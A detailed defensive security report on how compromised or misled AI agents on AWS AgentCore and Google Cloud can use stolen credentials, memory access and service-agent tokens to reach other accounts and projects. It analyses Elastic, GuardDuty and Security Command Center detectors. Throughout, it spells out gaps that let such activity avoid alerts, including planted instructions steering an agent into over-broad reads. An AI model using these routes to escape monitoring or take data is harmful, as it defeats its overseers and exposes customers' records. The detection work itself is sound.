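An attacker who controls one agent may be able to use another agent's access. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that AgentCore's starter toolkit created execution roles with permissions across the whole account. In *AgentCore or AgentSore*, Torkura (2026) describes how his security firm, Mitigant, tested those permissions. The firm placed two agents in one account, gave the attacking agent the toolkit's role, and tried four ways of using that role against the other agent.

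The attacking agent could copy the other agent's software image, which contained an identifier that let it read and alter the other agent's memory. It could also send instructions to the other agent directly, and it could run code in any interpreter in the account, which gave it that interpreter's role. The attack took under a minute. In the memory test, a single request returned past conversations that included working credentials and revenue figures.

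All of this happened within one account, but other accounts may trust the agent that was taken over. For example, if the retailer's marketing agent can instruct its support agent, an intruder who controls the marketing agent can ask the support agent for records from the order table in the data account. The data account's log would show only the support agent's usual role.

Torkura found that even with data events switched on, CloudTrail logs an attacker's write to an agent's memory but hides the text. This makes it hard for the agent's owner to judge whether to trust the agent afterwards.

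AWS changed its documentation to state that the automatically created roles are for development and testing. AWS's *Runtime Permissions* also recommends a newer command-line tool for new projects. These changes do not narrow the permissions of roles already deployed, so anyone who used the toolkit should check their roles.

### Elastic's rule for stolen execution roles

Stolen execution role credentials work on the attacker's machine, unlike a Google Cloud token bound to its runtime. CloudTrail records the attacker's calls under the agent's identity, so a detection rule has to match something unusual about the calls themselves.

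Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime* (2026) looks for a role calling an AWS service that it doesn't normally use. In outline, it works like this:

```
Take each successful CloudTrail record where
    the caller is an assumed role
    the role's name begins with "AgentCore-"
        or contains "BedrockAgentCore"
    the service called is not one of
        Bedrock, including calls to models
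        AgentCore, including calls to agents
        CloudWatch Logs, CloudWatch metrics or X-Ray
        Elastic Container Registry, private or public

Raise an alert if this role has not called this service
    in the past 7 days
```

This is a first-seen rule, which alerts when a combination of values appears for the first time in a set period. The rule excludes the services an agent needs to run, which are those for calling a model, writing logs and fetching its software image. Elastic runs the rule every five minutes over the previous nine minutes of records and rates its alerts as high severity, with a risk score of 73.

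Despite its title, the rule doesn't check where a call came from, so a stolen credential used from an unfamiliar network raises no alert if the service is familiar. When an alert does occur, Elastic tells analysts to compare the call's network address and client software with those the agent usually uses.

The role-name patterns are another weakness, because they match the default role that the AWS console creates, whose name begins with "AmazonBedrockAgentCoreRuntimeDefaultServiceRole", but not "agent-role-orders", which follows AWS's naming advice. Elastic says customers may need to adjust the filter, and the retailer would have to do so before the rule could detect anything its support agent did.

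#### An agent that only calls models

The rule works best for an agent that answers general questions and uses no data outside its instructions. The agent's ordinary work triggers no alerts. If an intruder steals its credentials and asks STS which role they belong to, a common first step, the rule raises an alert because the agent has never called STS.

But an intruder who uses only the excluded services will not trigger the rule. They could run expensive models at the retailer's cost. If the role had the starter toolkit's permissions, they could also carry out all four attacks that Torkura tested, because those use AgentCore or the container registry. The rule also ignores denied calls, so an intruder who tries ten other services and is denied each time causes no alert.

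#### An agent that reads storage every day

Suppose a second agent reads a product catalogue from a storage bucket each morning, and the company logs those reads. The rule produces this sequence:

```
Day 1     The agent reads the catalogue.
          Role and storage service not seen before: false alert.

Day 2     The agent reads the catalogue.
          Seen yesterday: no alert.

Day 12    An intruder uses the stolen credentials to read
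          a payroll file from another bucket.
          Storage seen yesterday: no alert.
```

The rule records the service but not the bucket or the account that owns it. If the execution role has access to a bucket in the data account, an intruder can start reading from it without raising an alert. An agent that reads its catalogue once a month raises a false alert every time, because the rule's record expires after seven days.

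If the company doesn't log reads of individual files, the rule misses both the agent's reads and the intruder's. Turning that logging on later could produce many false alerts at once, one for each agent whose storage reads hadn't been logged before.

#### An agent that assumes a role in another account

The retailer's support agent assumes OrderReader in the data account to look up orders. Its first AssumeRole call raises a high-severity alert, although the data team allowed this access. Elastic advises confirming that the access is approved and then excluding that role and service. Even without an exclusion, the rule stops alerting if the agent uses the role every day.

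From then on, the rule treats every successful STS call by this role as familiar. An intruder could use the stolen credentials to assume a different role, such as one in the finance account, without triggering an alert. Agents that follow AWS's advice to narrow their permissions for each tool are particularly exposed because they call STS all the time.

The rule also misses the agent's reads in the data account, because that account logs them under OrderReader, a name that matches neither pattern.

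For agents of this kind, a better first-seen rule would track which accounts each execution role enters instead of which services it calls. Once recorded, the support agent's access to the data account would no longer raise alerts, but its first access to the finance account still would. Neither version of the rule can detect an intruder who uses the stolen credentials only to assume OrderReader and read orders.

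### Rules for changes that open access

A defender can also look for the policy change that allowed outside access. The software firm edits the policies on the runtime and its endpoint to admit a new client, and an intruder who wants lasting access could add their own account the same way. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Resource-Based Policy Modified or Deleted* (2026) raises a medium-severity alert when an identity changes or deletes such a policy for the first time in seven days. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Unauthorized Resource-Based Policy Modification Attempt* (2026) raises a low-severity alert for denied attempts.

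Both rules probably miss changes to AgentCore because they search for records with the service name "bedrock.amazonaws.com", while AWS's sample records for AgentCore use "bedrock-agentcore.amazonaws.com". Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role* searches for the AgentCore name, which is further evidence that the two rules miss these changes. A company can adapt the policy rules by adding the AgentCore name.

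Even for Bedrock itself, the first rule doesn't check who the new policy gives access to. Under its instructions, the analyst looks for outside account numbers, unfamiliar roles or access for everyone. If an intruder makes the change through an automated deployment system that edits policies every day, the rule won't raise an alert. A stricter rule would compare every account in the new policy with a list of approved ones. On AgentCore, each edit replaces the whole policy, so the rule would also have to distinguish the new account from those that already had access.

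Elastic's rule for new AgentCore resources covers the method in which an attacker creates a runtime with a powerful role. It excludes resources created through CloudFormation, AWS's deployment service, presumably because many legitimate deployments use it. An attacker who deployed through CloudFormation, as AWS's recommended command-line tool for AgentCore does, would avoid the alert.

Agents can also cross accounts in Bedrock Agents, an AWS service in which an agent acts by calling functions. Someone can create an agent that calls a function in another account, and the function's owner can keep any data it receives. Elastic's rule *AWS Bedrock Agent Created by IAM User or Root* tells analysts to check whether the function belongs to another account, but its query doesn't test for this. The rule raises a low-severity alert only when someone creates the agent with long-lived credentials or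 the account's root login.

Elastic's rule excludes assumed roles to prevent false alerts from deployment systems and from engineers who sign in through a central service, so an intruder who creates the agent from an assumed role avoids it. A rule that compared the function's account number with the agent's could include those roles without alerting on every deployment. It should also cover functions that someone attaches after creating the agent.

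Elastic's rule *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Runtime Prompt Targeting Credentials or Instance Metadata* (2026) searches prompts for requests for the agent's credentials. It alerts even if the model refuses. An attacker who uses the command permission that BeyondTrust examined can avoid this rule because no prompt reaches the model.

### What GuardDuty detects

Amazon GuardDuty, AWS's threat detection service, has two findings for credentials that were created for an EC2 instance (an AWS virtual machine) but used away from it, according to AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types*. One covers use from a network address or private connection that belongs to another AWS account, and the other covers use from outside AWS.

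Both have high severity by default. For use from another account, GuardDuty lowers this to medium if the account is affiliated with the customer's own AWS environment. If activity continues from the same outside account, GuardDuty eventually treats it as expected and stops reporting it, though it reassesses that account as behaviour changes.

These findings depend on the account a request comes from, not the account it reaches. If the support agent ran on an EC2 instance and read the order table in the data account, its request would come from the support account's network, and GuardDuty would not report it. If an intruder copied the credentials to a machine in their own AWS account and read the same table, GuardDuty should report it, but it would not if the intruder used another machine in the support account.

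AgentCore's credentials reach the microVM in a similar way, but AWS describes both findings as applying only to EC2 instances. The retailer shouldn't rely on either finding to cover an AgentCore execution role unless a test shows that it does.

GuardDuty's findings for anomalous behaviour also apply outside EC2. They use a machine learning model that evaluates requests by who made them, where they came from, and which operation they called. If someone used the support agent's role to retrieve stored passwords in an unusual way, GuardDuty could raise a medium-severity finding. However, these findings draw only on management events, so they would not detect a thief who only reads the order table.

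GuardDuty's optional AI Protection feature covers calls to models. According to AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types*, the feature builds a baseline of which models each identity normally calls, from which addresses and with what client software. It can therefore report an intruder who runs models with stolen credentials, a case that Elastic's execution role rule leaves out. The finding has low severity by default, so a team that reviews only high-severity alerts would miss it.

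## Google Cloud's detectors for AI agents that reach other projects

AWS often identifies a caller from another account only by an opaque ID, so the data team has to ask the support team which agent made a request. On Google Cloud, the data team can usually identify the agent without asking, because an agent's name includes the number of the project it runs in. Google's Security Command Center, which collects security findings for customers, also has detectors for AI agents, several of which look for access to other projects. These mostly detect agents that are refused access or that obtain another identity's token. An agent that reads another project's data using its own permissions will probably trigger none of them.

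### What an agent's name contains

Google supports agent identities on Agent Runtime, which hosts agents' code, and on Gemini Enterprise and Cloud Run. The identities' names follow SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs. Google Cloud also gives each agent a certificate that proves its identity. Each certificate is valid for 24 hours, and Google renews it automatically.

Suppose the retailer runs its two systems on Google Cloud. The agent is in the support project, number 1111111111, and the orders are in the data project, number 2222222222. The agent's name would look like this, on a single line:

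```
principal://agents.global.org-123456789012.system.id.goog
    /resources/aiplatform/projects/1111111111
    /locations/us-central1/reasoningEngines/5550001
```

| Part of the name | Meaning |
|---|---|
| agents.global.org-123456789012.system.id.goog | The trust domain, which contains the number of the retailer's organisation |
| resources/aiplatform | The service that hosts the agent (for Gemini Enterprise it is "discoveryengine") |
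| projects/1111111111 | The source project |
| locations/us-central1 | The region |
| reasoningEngines/5550001 | The agent's own resource on Agent Runtime |

If a project doesn't belong to an organisation, its trust domain contains the project's number instead, according to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*. Google sets the whole name and customers can't edit it, so it is better evidence than an AWS session name that the caller chooses.

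Some agents don't have a name of this kind because they run under a service account or a service agent. A team can find them by checking the effectiveIdentity field, which Google's API returns for every agent on Agent Runtime. Google's sample of that field has a project ID where the principal has a project number, so a script that compares the field with the principal should accept either one.

A new agent can write its own logs, call models and use its own sessions and memory. To let it read the orders, the data team grants a role to the agent's principal. The team could also grant the role to every Agent Runtime agent in the support project or the whole organisation, including any deployed later. An organisation-wide grant would let an agent that the marketing team deployed next year read the orders. Google suggests using these broader grants for basic needs such as logging, and granting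 access to data one agent at a time.

### Comparing project numbers

When the support agent reads the order table directly, the data project's log records the agent as the principal. The agent's name contains project number 1111111111 and the log entry belongs to project 2222222222, so the data team can tell from its own log that the access crossed projects. If the trust domain contains another organisation's number, the agent came from outside the company.

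Every Google project has both a number and a readable ID, and Google's sample findings identify the log entry's project by its ID. The retailer therefore needs a list that matches IDs to numbers. With that list, the search is simple:

```
In each project's audit logs, take every entry where
    the principal begins with "principal://agents.global."
    the project number in the principal differs from
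        the number of the project the entry belongs to

List the agent, the project it reached, the method and the time
```

The search misses agents that run under service accounts. It also misses calls that an agent makes with a token for a service account in the data project, because those calls show the service account as the caller. The request for the token still shows the agent's name, if the project logs such requests.

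### Token binding and its opt-out

Google's token binding relies on mutual TLS, in which each side of a connection proves its identity with a certificate. When an agent calls a Google service, Google accepts the agent's token only with the matching certificate. Someone who steals only the token gets a 401 error with the message "Context-Aware Access requirements are not met". The protection depends on the certificate's private key staying inside the runtime.

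Agents that connect through Google's Agent Gateway also use a method called Demonstrating Proof of Possession for calls beyond the gateway. The caller signs each request with a private key to show that it is the token's rightful holder.

A customer can turn off token binding when creating an agent by setting the environment variable GOOGLE_API_PREVENT_AGENT_TOKEN_SHARING_FOR_GCP_SERVICES to false. Google allows this for unusual cases, such as agents that have to share tokens, but strongly discourages it because it exposes the agent to credential theft. Defenders should look for agents with this setting, since a token stolen from one of them could work on any machine.

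Token binding doesn't stop a misled agent from using its own access. Google describes binding only for an agent's own tokens, so an intruder who controls the agent might be able to get a service account's token and use it elsewhere. Four of Google's detectors look for agents that create service account tokens.

### Six detectors for agents

The detectors belong to Event Threat Detection, a part of Security Command Center's Premium tier that searches a customer's logs for signs of attack. Google Cloud says a finding generally appears within 15 minutes of the log entry. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview*, the agent detectors are on by default and cover agents deployed to Agent Runtime. An agent on Cloud Run can have the same kind of identity, but these detectors may not cover it.

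| What the detector looks for | Log it reads | Default severity | ATT&CK technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized API call to an outside project | Admin Activity | Low | Cloud Infrastructure Discovery (T1580) |
| Cross-project access token | IAM Data Access | Low | Access Token Manipulation: Token Impersonation/Theft (T1134.001)* |
| Cross-project OpenID token | IAM Data Access | Low | Valid Accounts: Cloud Accounts (T1078.004) |
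| Token made with signJwt | IAM Data Access | Low | Steal Application Access Token (T1528) |
| Token made through implicit delegation | IAM Data Access | Low | Steal Application Access Token (T1528)* |
| Excessive denials | Admin Activity | Medium | Valid Accounts: Cloud Accounts (T1078.004)* |

\* Google's mapping for the general version of the detector, which isn't specific to AI agents.

Google lists none of the six under lateral movement, so an analyst who filters findings by that tactic will not see them.

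#### Refused calls

The first detector detects when an agent calls another project without authorisation. The severity rises from low to medium if the call affects sensitive data. Google says such a call can mean someone is trying to learn about a project's resources or switch its services on or off.

However, the detector reads only the Admin Activity log, which covers changes. According to Sysdig, a cloud security vendor, requests to read data or configuration go into the Data Access log. An agent that looks around another project without trying to change anything may therefore not trigger the detector, even though Google classifies the detector under discovery.

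Google Cloud's *Discovery* page for this finding tells analysts to search for the caller's other activity by email address, but the page's sample finding has no email address, only the agent's full name in the `principalSubject` field. For agents with their own identity, analysts will probably have to search for that name.

A redeployed agent could cause this finding innocently, because the data project refuses its new principal until someone renews the grants.

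The detector for excessive denials looks for an agent that repeatedly attempts changes it isn't allowed to make, across several methods and services. Google Cloud's *Initial Access* page describes the general version, which lists up to ten kinds of failed action and how often each occurred. Its sample contains seven failed attempts to change an access policy and three to create a service account key. An AI agent might produce a similar pattern with no attacker involved, because a model that is refused one action may try others. The detector may miss an intruder who keeps trying a single method.

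#### Tokens for other identities

The other four detectors look for an agent that obtains a token for a service account. An agent needs the right permission to do this.

An access token lets the agent call Google services as the service account. An OpenID token proves the account's identity to a program that checks these tokens, like one of the retailer's services. Google has a separate detector for each type of token, and both look for requests that cross projects.

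An agent can also use the signJwt method to sign a statement with the service account's key, then exchange the signed statement for an access token. Implicit delegation lets the agent go through an intermediate account. If the agent has the implicit delegation permission on service account A, and A is allowed to create tokens for service account B, the agent can get a token for B. Google's descriptions of these two detectors don't mention projects, so they presumably also alert on tokens created within a single project. An analyst has to check which project the service account belongs to.

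All four have low severity, which seems reasonable for a step that many legitimate systems take.

#### Preview status and old names

Google still labels all six detectors as previews. Google Cloud's *Security Command Center* (2026) release notes list new rules for AI agents on 22 April 2026, but no general availability release for any of the agent detectors through 13 August.

Google has also renamed the service, from Vertex AI Agent Engine to Agent Runtime, and its findings. The OpenID finding appears in an older Google Cloud list as "Agent Engine Suspicious Token Generation (cross-project OpenID token)" and is now called "AI Agent Cross-Project OpenID Token Generation". A saved search for the old name would presumably miss new findings. The rule names inside the findings still begin with "agent_engine", so filtering on them is safer.

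### An OpenID token finding, field by field

Suppose the data project runs a returns service that accepts requests only from a certain service account in that project. The support agent asks Google for an OpenID token for the account so that it can call the service. The resulting finding might look like this, with invented values and only the most useful fields:

```
category              Privilege Escalation: AI Agent Cross-Project
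                      OpenID Token Generation
severity              LOW
access
  callerIp            203.0.113.24
  serviceName         iamcredentials.googleapis.com
  methodName          GenerateIdToken
  principalSubject    principal://agents.global.org-123456789012...
                      /projects/1111111111/.../reasoningEngines/5550001
affectedResources     .../projects/-/serviceAccounts/1048576000001
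                      .../projects/2222222222
logEntries
  logId               cloudaudit.googleapis.com/data_access
  resourceContainer   projects/retail-data
  insertId            EXAMPLE7Q2
```

The method name shows that the caller requested an identity token. The principalSubject field identifies the caller as agent 5550001 in the support project. The first affected resource is the service account, listed by numeric ID with a dash in place of its project. The second is the data project. The project numbers 1111111111 and 2222222222 differ, so the request crossed projects.

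The example assumes that the second affected resource is the project that holds the service account. The sample on Google Cloud's *Privilege Escalation* page for this finding doesn't show whether this is correct, because it uses the same placeholder for the agent's project and the affected project. A team can check by deliberately triggering the detector, which Google suggests for testing a configuration.

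The agent name in the sample contains "agents-nonprod" and "staging-aiplatform", which look like leftovers from a test environment. A filter that copies this name would not match the names Google documents for customers' agents.

The finding includes a link that searches for the original log entry by time and insertId. Neither the finding nor that link shows what the agent did with the token. To find out, the data team would have to look in the returns service's own logs for requests from the service account shortly afterwards. Google also recommends checking for other findings on the same resource at about the same time.

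#### Deciding whether to remove the access

Google Cloud advises customers to check first whether the agent needs tokens from another project. The support agent needs one to call the returns service, so this finding may be harmless. If nobody can explain the need, Google recommends removing the role binding in the target project that lets the source project's principal create tokens. The data team can do this without help from the support team.

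This works only if the binding is in the data project. If the permission comes from a folder or the organisation, an administrator at that level has to remove it. Removing the binding probably doesn't cancel tokens Google has already issued, so the agent may be able to use its last token until it expires.

If an intruder may have taken over the agent, Google advises deleting its Agent Runtime instance, which removes the agent's identity. The retailer would lose its support agent until it deployed another. Google also recommends backing up the logs of affected resources for forensic work, so the retailer should save the agent's logs before deleting the instance. Google describes this guidance as informal and doesn't guarantee that it will work.

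Event Threat Detection also produces a finding when someone grants an AI agent the Token Creator role, which lets the agent create tokens for service accounts. This lets a defender act before the agent creates any. Grants on a project, a folder and the whole organisation each have a separate finding. A grant on a project covers all of that project's service accounts, so the data team should probably grant the role only on the one account the agent needs.

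### The logs that must be on, and what a project-level activation loses

The four token detectors read the IAM Data Access log, which is off by default, like the Data Access logs of most Google services. Sysdig attributes this default to how quickly such logs grow. Google switches the detectors on, but they can't find anything until the customer switches on the log. For tokens that cross projects, the customer presumably needs the log in the target project, because the service account is there. The simplest solution is to turn on IAM Data Access logging for the whole organisation.

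The other two detectors don't have this problem. Google Cloud's *Overview of Event Threat Detection* states that Google always writes Admin Activity logs and that customers can't disable them.

Customers can activate Security Command Center for an organisation or for a single project. If they activate it only for a single project, such as the data project, they don't get the detectors for cross-project access tokens and cross-project OpenID tokens. They can still use the detectors for refused calls, signJwt and implicit delegation.

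This gap has mattered more since 27 July 2026, when Google began letting Premium customers enable AI Protection on individual projects. AI Protection includes threat detection for agents, so the retailer's support team could enable it for its own project and reasonably assume that it would report an agent creating tokens in other projects. Another advantage of organisation-level activation is that Event Threat Detection starts reading the logs of new projects as teams create them.

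### Which detector sees a permitted read?

Suppose the data team keeps customer orders in a table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, and grants the support agent permission to read the table. A customer's message contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them and reads every customer's orders instead of one customer's.

The unauthorized-call detector doesn't alert, because the data project allows the agent's call. The four token detectors don't alert either, because the agent uses its own identity and doesn't create a token for a service account. Since the call is allowed, it also produces no denials to count.

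Google's other agent detectors don't cover this case. One detects an agent investigating its own permissions, and another detects an agent fetching a service account's token from the runtime's metadata server, but the support agent doesn't need to do either. Google Cloud also monitors processes inside the runtime for malicious programs, reverse shells and other signs of attack, but an agent following planted text can send its requests through its ordinary code.

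The detectors for stolen data depend on where the data goes:

| What the agent does with BigQuery data | Finding and default severity |
|---|---|
| Saves it as a table outside the organisation | Data exfiltration to external table, high |
| Extracts it to a storage bucket outside the organisation, or to a public one inside it | Data extraction, low |
| Copies it to the support project | None of the exfiltration findings |
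| Puts it in a reply to a customer | None of the exfiltration findings |

Similar high-severity findings cover agents that export data from Cloud SQL, Google's managed database service, to an external or public bucket. In a project-level activation, the Cloud SQL findings and the BigQuery extraction finding are available only if the parent organisation has enabled the older Standard tier.

Google can sometimes report the grant that makes access possible. One finding covers sensitive roles granted to an external AI agent. Another covers sensitive roles that an agent grants, with medium or high severity depending on the role, according to Google Cloud's *Persistence* page. Neither finding applies to the retailer's case, because a member of the data team gave a role to an agent in the same organisation.

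Google's agent detectors are therefore unlikely to report the permitted read. Comparing project numbers does find it, because the log entry shows an agent from project 1111111111 reading data in project 2222222222. The entry should exist even if the data team has changed no settings, because BigQuery, unlike most Google services, writes its Data Access log by default.

The same comparison can serve as a first-seen rule, which alerts when an agent accesses a project for the first time. It would catch the support agent's first access to the data project, but it would also alert after every redeployment. Once the agent reads orders every day, the rule no longer helps detect when it is following planted instructions, so the data team would have to notice that it was reading far more orders than usual.

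### Limiting where an agent can go

A principal access boundary is a policy that limits which resources a principal can reach, whatever roles it holds. If the retailer restricts its marketing agents to the marketing folder, they can't read the order table even if the data team grants access to every agent in the organisation. The boundary can't stop the support agent from reading too many orders, because that agent's boundary has to include the data project.

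Google's example of such a boundary restricts access to one folder but applies to every identity in the organisation. A company that copied it unchanged could restrict its staff as well as its agents. Google describes its sample deny policy as stopping agents from creating or deleting storage buckets, but the permissions listed in the policy are for creating roles and deleting buckets.

VPC Service Controls put a perimeter around services such as BigQuery in selected projects and restrict access and data transfers across it. Rules for entering or leaving the perimeter can name individual agent identities. The data team could put the order table inside a perimeter and admit only the support agent.

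The perimeter also makes some direct access easier to detect. Suppose an organisation-wide grant gives the marketing agent permission to read the order table. The read succeeds and causes no finding if there is no perimeter, but with a perimeter Google refuses the request, and the agent detector for BigQuery perimeter violations should report it with low severity.

An intruder who can edit the perimeter could admit the marketing agent before using the agent. Event Threat Detection has a low-severity finding for changes that weaken an existing perimeter, but that finding isn't available for project-level activations.

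## Vertex AI service agents that reached customer and Google projects

On Google Cloud, only agents deployed with an agent identity get their own names in the logs. By default, all other agents in a project run under the same service agent. In early 2026, researchers at two security companies, Palo Alto Networks and XM Cyber, separately showed that someone who controls an agent's code can take the service agent's credentials. Palo Alto's researchers used the credentials to read data in the customer's project and in Google's own projects.

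Both teams tested the service under its old name, Vertex AI Agent Engine. Google has since made Vertex AI's features part of Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to ITPro's *Google expands Gemini Enterprise, consolidates Vertex AI services to simplify agent deployment*.

### The three projects behind one agent

If the retailer's support team deploys its agent this way, the agent depends on three projects. The support project is the consumer project, Google's term for the customer's own project. The agent's code runs in a tenant project, which Google manages and dedicates to that deployment. (Tenant projects are unrelated to Entra tenants.) The underlying service is in the producer project, which also belongs to Google.

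When the agent reads a file from the support team's storage, a program in Google's tenant project is therefore accessing the customer's project, and it needs an identity that the customer's project accepts. A developer's login would be a poor choice because the agent has to keep working after the developer logs off. Google Cloud's *使用 IAM 进行 Vertex AI 访问权限控制*, the Chinese edition of its access control guide, explains that a long-running resource has an identity separate from its creator's. The resource can read whatever that identity's permissions allow, even if its creator has fewer permissions.

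The default identity is the service agent. When Google creates this account, it automatically grants the account a role on the customer's project, according to Google Cloud's *Service agents*. The support team doesn't choose the role's permissions and could easily overlook them, because the console lists Google's grants only if the user ticks a box.

The customer sometimes has to grant access to Google's side as well. According to Google Cloud's *Set up the environment*, if the support team supplies its own container image (a package of software and everything it needs to run), it has to let an account from the tenant project read that image. A company that restricts grants to its own organisation has to make an exception for Google first.

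Customers can also let a service agent read storage buckets and BigQuery tables in their other projects, as Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* describes. If the data team gave the support project's default service agent permission to read the order table, every AI agent running under that account could read it.

### What Unit 42 could read

*Double Agents* describes a test that Palo Alto's Unit 42 ran in a controlled environment. *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, dates the disclosure to 31 March. Unit 42 reports only its own test, although the entry's title could suggest a real attack. The Hacker News (2026) identifies the researcher as Ofir Shaty.

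Unit 42 built a test agent with Google's Agent Development Kit and gave it a tool that queried the runtime's metadata service, which provides programs with information about the machine they run on. The metadata service's response included an access token for the service agent. Anyone who called the test agent received the token in its reply.

This attack required control of the agent's code. Unit 42 deployed the malicious agent itself, but a real attacker would have to get one into a company's project. Unit 42 suggests that attackers could do this by disguising the agent as a productivity tool and sharing it with developers.

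The token gave the researchers access to all three projects. In the consumer project, they could read all data in every Cloud Storage bucket because the service agent's default role let it list buckets and read their contents. An agent that only answers questions about delivery times would have had the same access.

In the tenant project, the researchers found files from the agent's deployment, including its packaged code, a list of the software it required and instructions for building its container image. The instructions contained the names of internal Google projects and storage buckets.

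Unit 42 used the service agent's credentials to download private container images from the producer project. These images form the core of Google's agent runtime, and Google refused ordinary user accounts access to the same repositories. The runtime probably needs some of the images, since Unit 42 first saw a repository's name in the logs of its own deployment. The credentials also allowed listing other restricted images, and it is less clear why an agent would need to do that.

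These images exposed Google's proprietary code, which an attacker could study for further weaknesses. Unit 42 does not report reading another customer's data.

#### What remained out of reach

Unit 42 found the name of a restricted Google bucket in the build instructions but could not see the bucket's contents because the service agent had no permission to open it.

The token's scopes, which limit the Google services it can be used for, included Gmail, Calendar and Drive. Customers couldn't edit these scopes. But a program also needs permission to read a particular mailbox or file, and Google doesn't grant the service agent that permission by default. An employee's email was therefore still protected, but only by this permission check.

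The most serious risk was that an attacker could alter an image that Google uses in production and so affect other customers. Google told Unit 42 that its controls prevent the service agent from doing this and that nobody can override them. Unit 42 accepted this but does not report trying to alter an image.

One of the deployment files stored the agent's code in Python's pickle format, and loading a pickle file can run code hidden in it. Unit 42 warned that an attacker who changed the file might gain lasting control of the agent, but didn't test this.

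### XM Cyber's two routes to a service agent

XM Cyber's *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) describes two ways an employee or intruder with few permissions could get a service agent's much broader ones. It came out more than two months before Unit 42's report.

The first requires permission to update an existing agent. The researchers added hidden code to one of the agent's tools, a currency converter. When anyone got the agent to use the tool, the code ran in the agent's runtime and could obtain the service agent's token. The token gave access to chat sessions, the agents' memories and the files in the project's storage buckets.

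An attacker using this route doesn't need permission to write to the customer's storage. Shparaga and Hasson found that the update could take its code from a public bucket in any account, so the attacker could keep the altered code in their own project and have Google's deployment process fetch it.

The second route involves Ray, a software library for spreading AI work across many machines. Google attaches another service agent, the Custom Code Service Agent, to the main machine of each Ray cluster. An identity with the read-only Vertex AI Viewer role could use Google's console to open a command line with full administrative rights on that machine and take the service agent's token.

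This requires only two read permissions and a Ray cluster in the project. The service agent's role also lets it create tokens for other service accounts, but the researchers found that the stolen token's scopes blocked this. The token still let a user with only viewer access read and write data in Cloud Storage and BigQuery.

Both routes are confused deputy problems. The researchers' examples stay within the customer's project, but the same token could presumably reach any other project where the customer had granted the service agent access, if the token's scopes allowed it.

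### Google's replies and what has changed

Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended" and forwarded the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was necessary. Google's position is easier to defend for the first route, since anyone allowed to update an agent is allowed to change the code it runs. It is much less convincing for Ray, because an administrator who gives a colleague a viewer role would hardly expect that role to include a command line with full control of a machine.

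After Unit 42's disclosure, Google revised its documentation to explain which resources, accounts and agents Vertex AI uses. Google also changed the deployment process in its Agent Development Kit, so Unit 42's original code may no longer work. Unit 42 does not report that Google narrowed the service agent's default role or removed its access to the private images.

Google treated two related findings as bugs and patched them:

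- In Dialogflow CX, Google's platform for building chatbots, someone with basic permissions could add code to one agent and potentially take control of every agent in the project. The agents shared a runtime with excessive permissions. SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026) reports that the security firm Varonis found the flaw and that Google patched it between April and June.
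- Another Unit 42 finding concerned uploads of machine learning models. An attacker could replace a customer's model with a malicious one, and its code could then steal tokens that gave access to other data in the same tenant project. Google has fixed this too, according to SC Media's *Google Cloud Vertex AI SDK flaw allowed model hijacking and code execution*.

A patch fixes the problem for every customer who installs it or whose service Google updates. If Google instead considers the broad access intentional, each customer has to restrict it.

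#### Bringing one's own service account

Google advised customers to replace the default service agent with a service account of their own. The support team could create one with permission to call models and read a single bucket of help articles. If an intruder stole that account's token, they could not use it to read the team's other buckets.

A separate account for each agent would also make the logs clearer, though it presumably wouldn't bring token binding.

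If the service account belongs to another project, such as the data team's, that team has to let the support project's Agent Platform Service Agent create tokens for the account. The data team also has to lift any policy that prevents other projects from using its service accounts.

#### What agent identity changes

Unlike the default service agent, an agent with its own identity doesn't get access to every storage bucket in the project. If Unit 42's test agent had used this kind of identity with its default roles, it should not have been able to read the customer's buckets, and token binding should have stopped anyone from using its token elsewhere.

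Customers have to choose agent identity themselves. Google Cloud recommended it in an older version of its set-up guide, from when the service was still called Vertex AI Agent Engine, but labelled it a preview. In a newer version, Google Cloud has dropped that label but still lists the shared service agent as the default.

### What the customer's logs would have shown

Suppose an intruder puts a malicious agent in the retailer's support project and then does what Unit 42 did. The support team would probably have an incomplete record:

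| Step | What the support team could find |
|---|---|
| Deploying or changing the agent | An Admin Activity entry with the identity that made the change |
| Taking the token | Possibly a text entry in the agent's runtime logs |
| Reading the support project's buckets | Data Access entries, if the team has switched them on |
| Reading the tenant and producer projects | Nothing in its own audit logs, because those projects belong to Google |

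A Data Access entry for one of the reads might look like this, with invented values and only the relevant fields:

```
principal     service-1111111111@gcp-sa-aiplatform-re
              .iam.gserviceaccount.com
method        storage.objects.get
resource      .../buckets/support-exports/objects/refunds.csv
project       1111111111
```

The principal in the log entry is a Google service agent, which the support team should expect to see because Google Cloud tells customers that service agents may appear in their audit logs. The entry doesn't identify which AI agent read the file, because all AI agents on the default setting share the service agent's account. The caller's network address might help, but only if the support team knows which addresses its AI agents normally use from Google's tenant project.

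Comparing project numbers doesn't help here either. The number in the service agent's address is the support project's own, so it matches the project where the read took place. The comparison works if the service agent goes on to read the data project:

```
In each project's audit logs, take every entry where
    the principal has the form service-NUMBER@gcp-sa-aiplatform-re
        .iam.gserviceaccount.com
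    NUMBER differs from the number of the project
        the entry belongs to

List the service agent, the project it reached, the resource and the time
```

This search finds some of the agents that a search for agent identities misses, but it also finds access that the data team approved. Google Cloud warns that the format of these addresses may change, so the search needs occasional checking.

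The support team has the best chance of finding the intruder at the first step, where it can check who deployed or updated each agent and whether the code came from a bucket outside the company. If the intruder used a developer's account, though, the log entry would resemble an ordinary release.

Only Google can investigate the reads in its own projects. Unit 42 found the name of a private repository in its deployment logs, but Google's normal deployment process had left it there. A customer couldn't use that entry to detect that someone had later downloaded images with a stolen token.

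### Would the metadata-service detector have fired?

Both research teams took a service agent's token from the metadata server, a step that one of Security Command Center's agent detectors is designed to detect. According to Google Cloud, the detector's finding identifies the agent and links to a log entry that describes the request. The finding would be more useful than the storage log, which identifies only the shared account.

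Based on that description, the detector should cover Unit 42's test and XM Cyber's first route. But Google publishes no test results for it, and neither research team reports whether it fired. Shparaga and Hasson recommend Google's threat detection for agents to monitor for these attacks but don't describe testing it.

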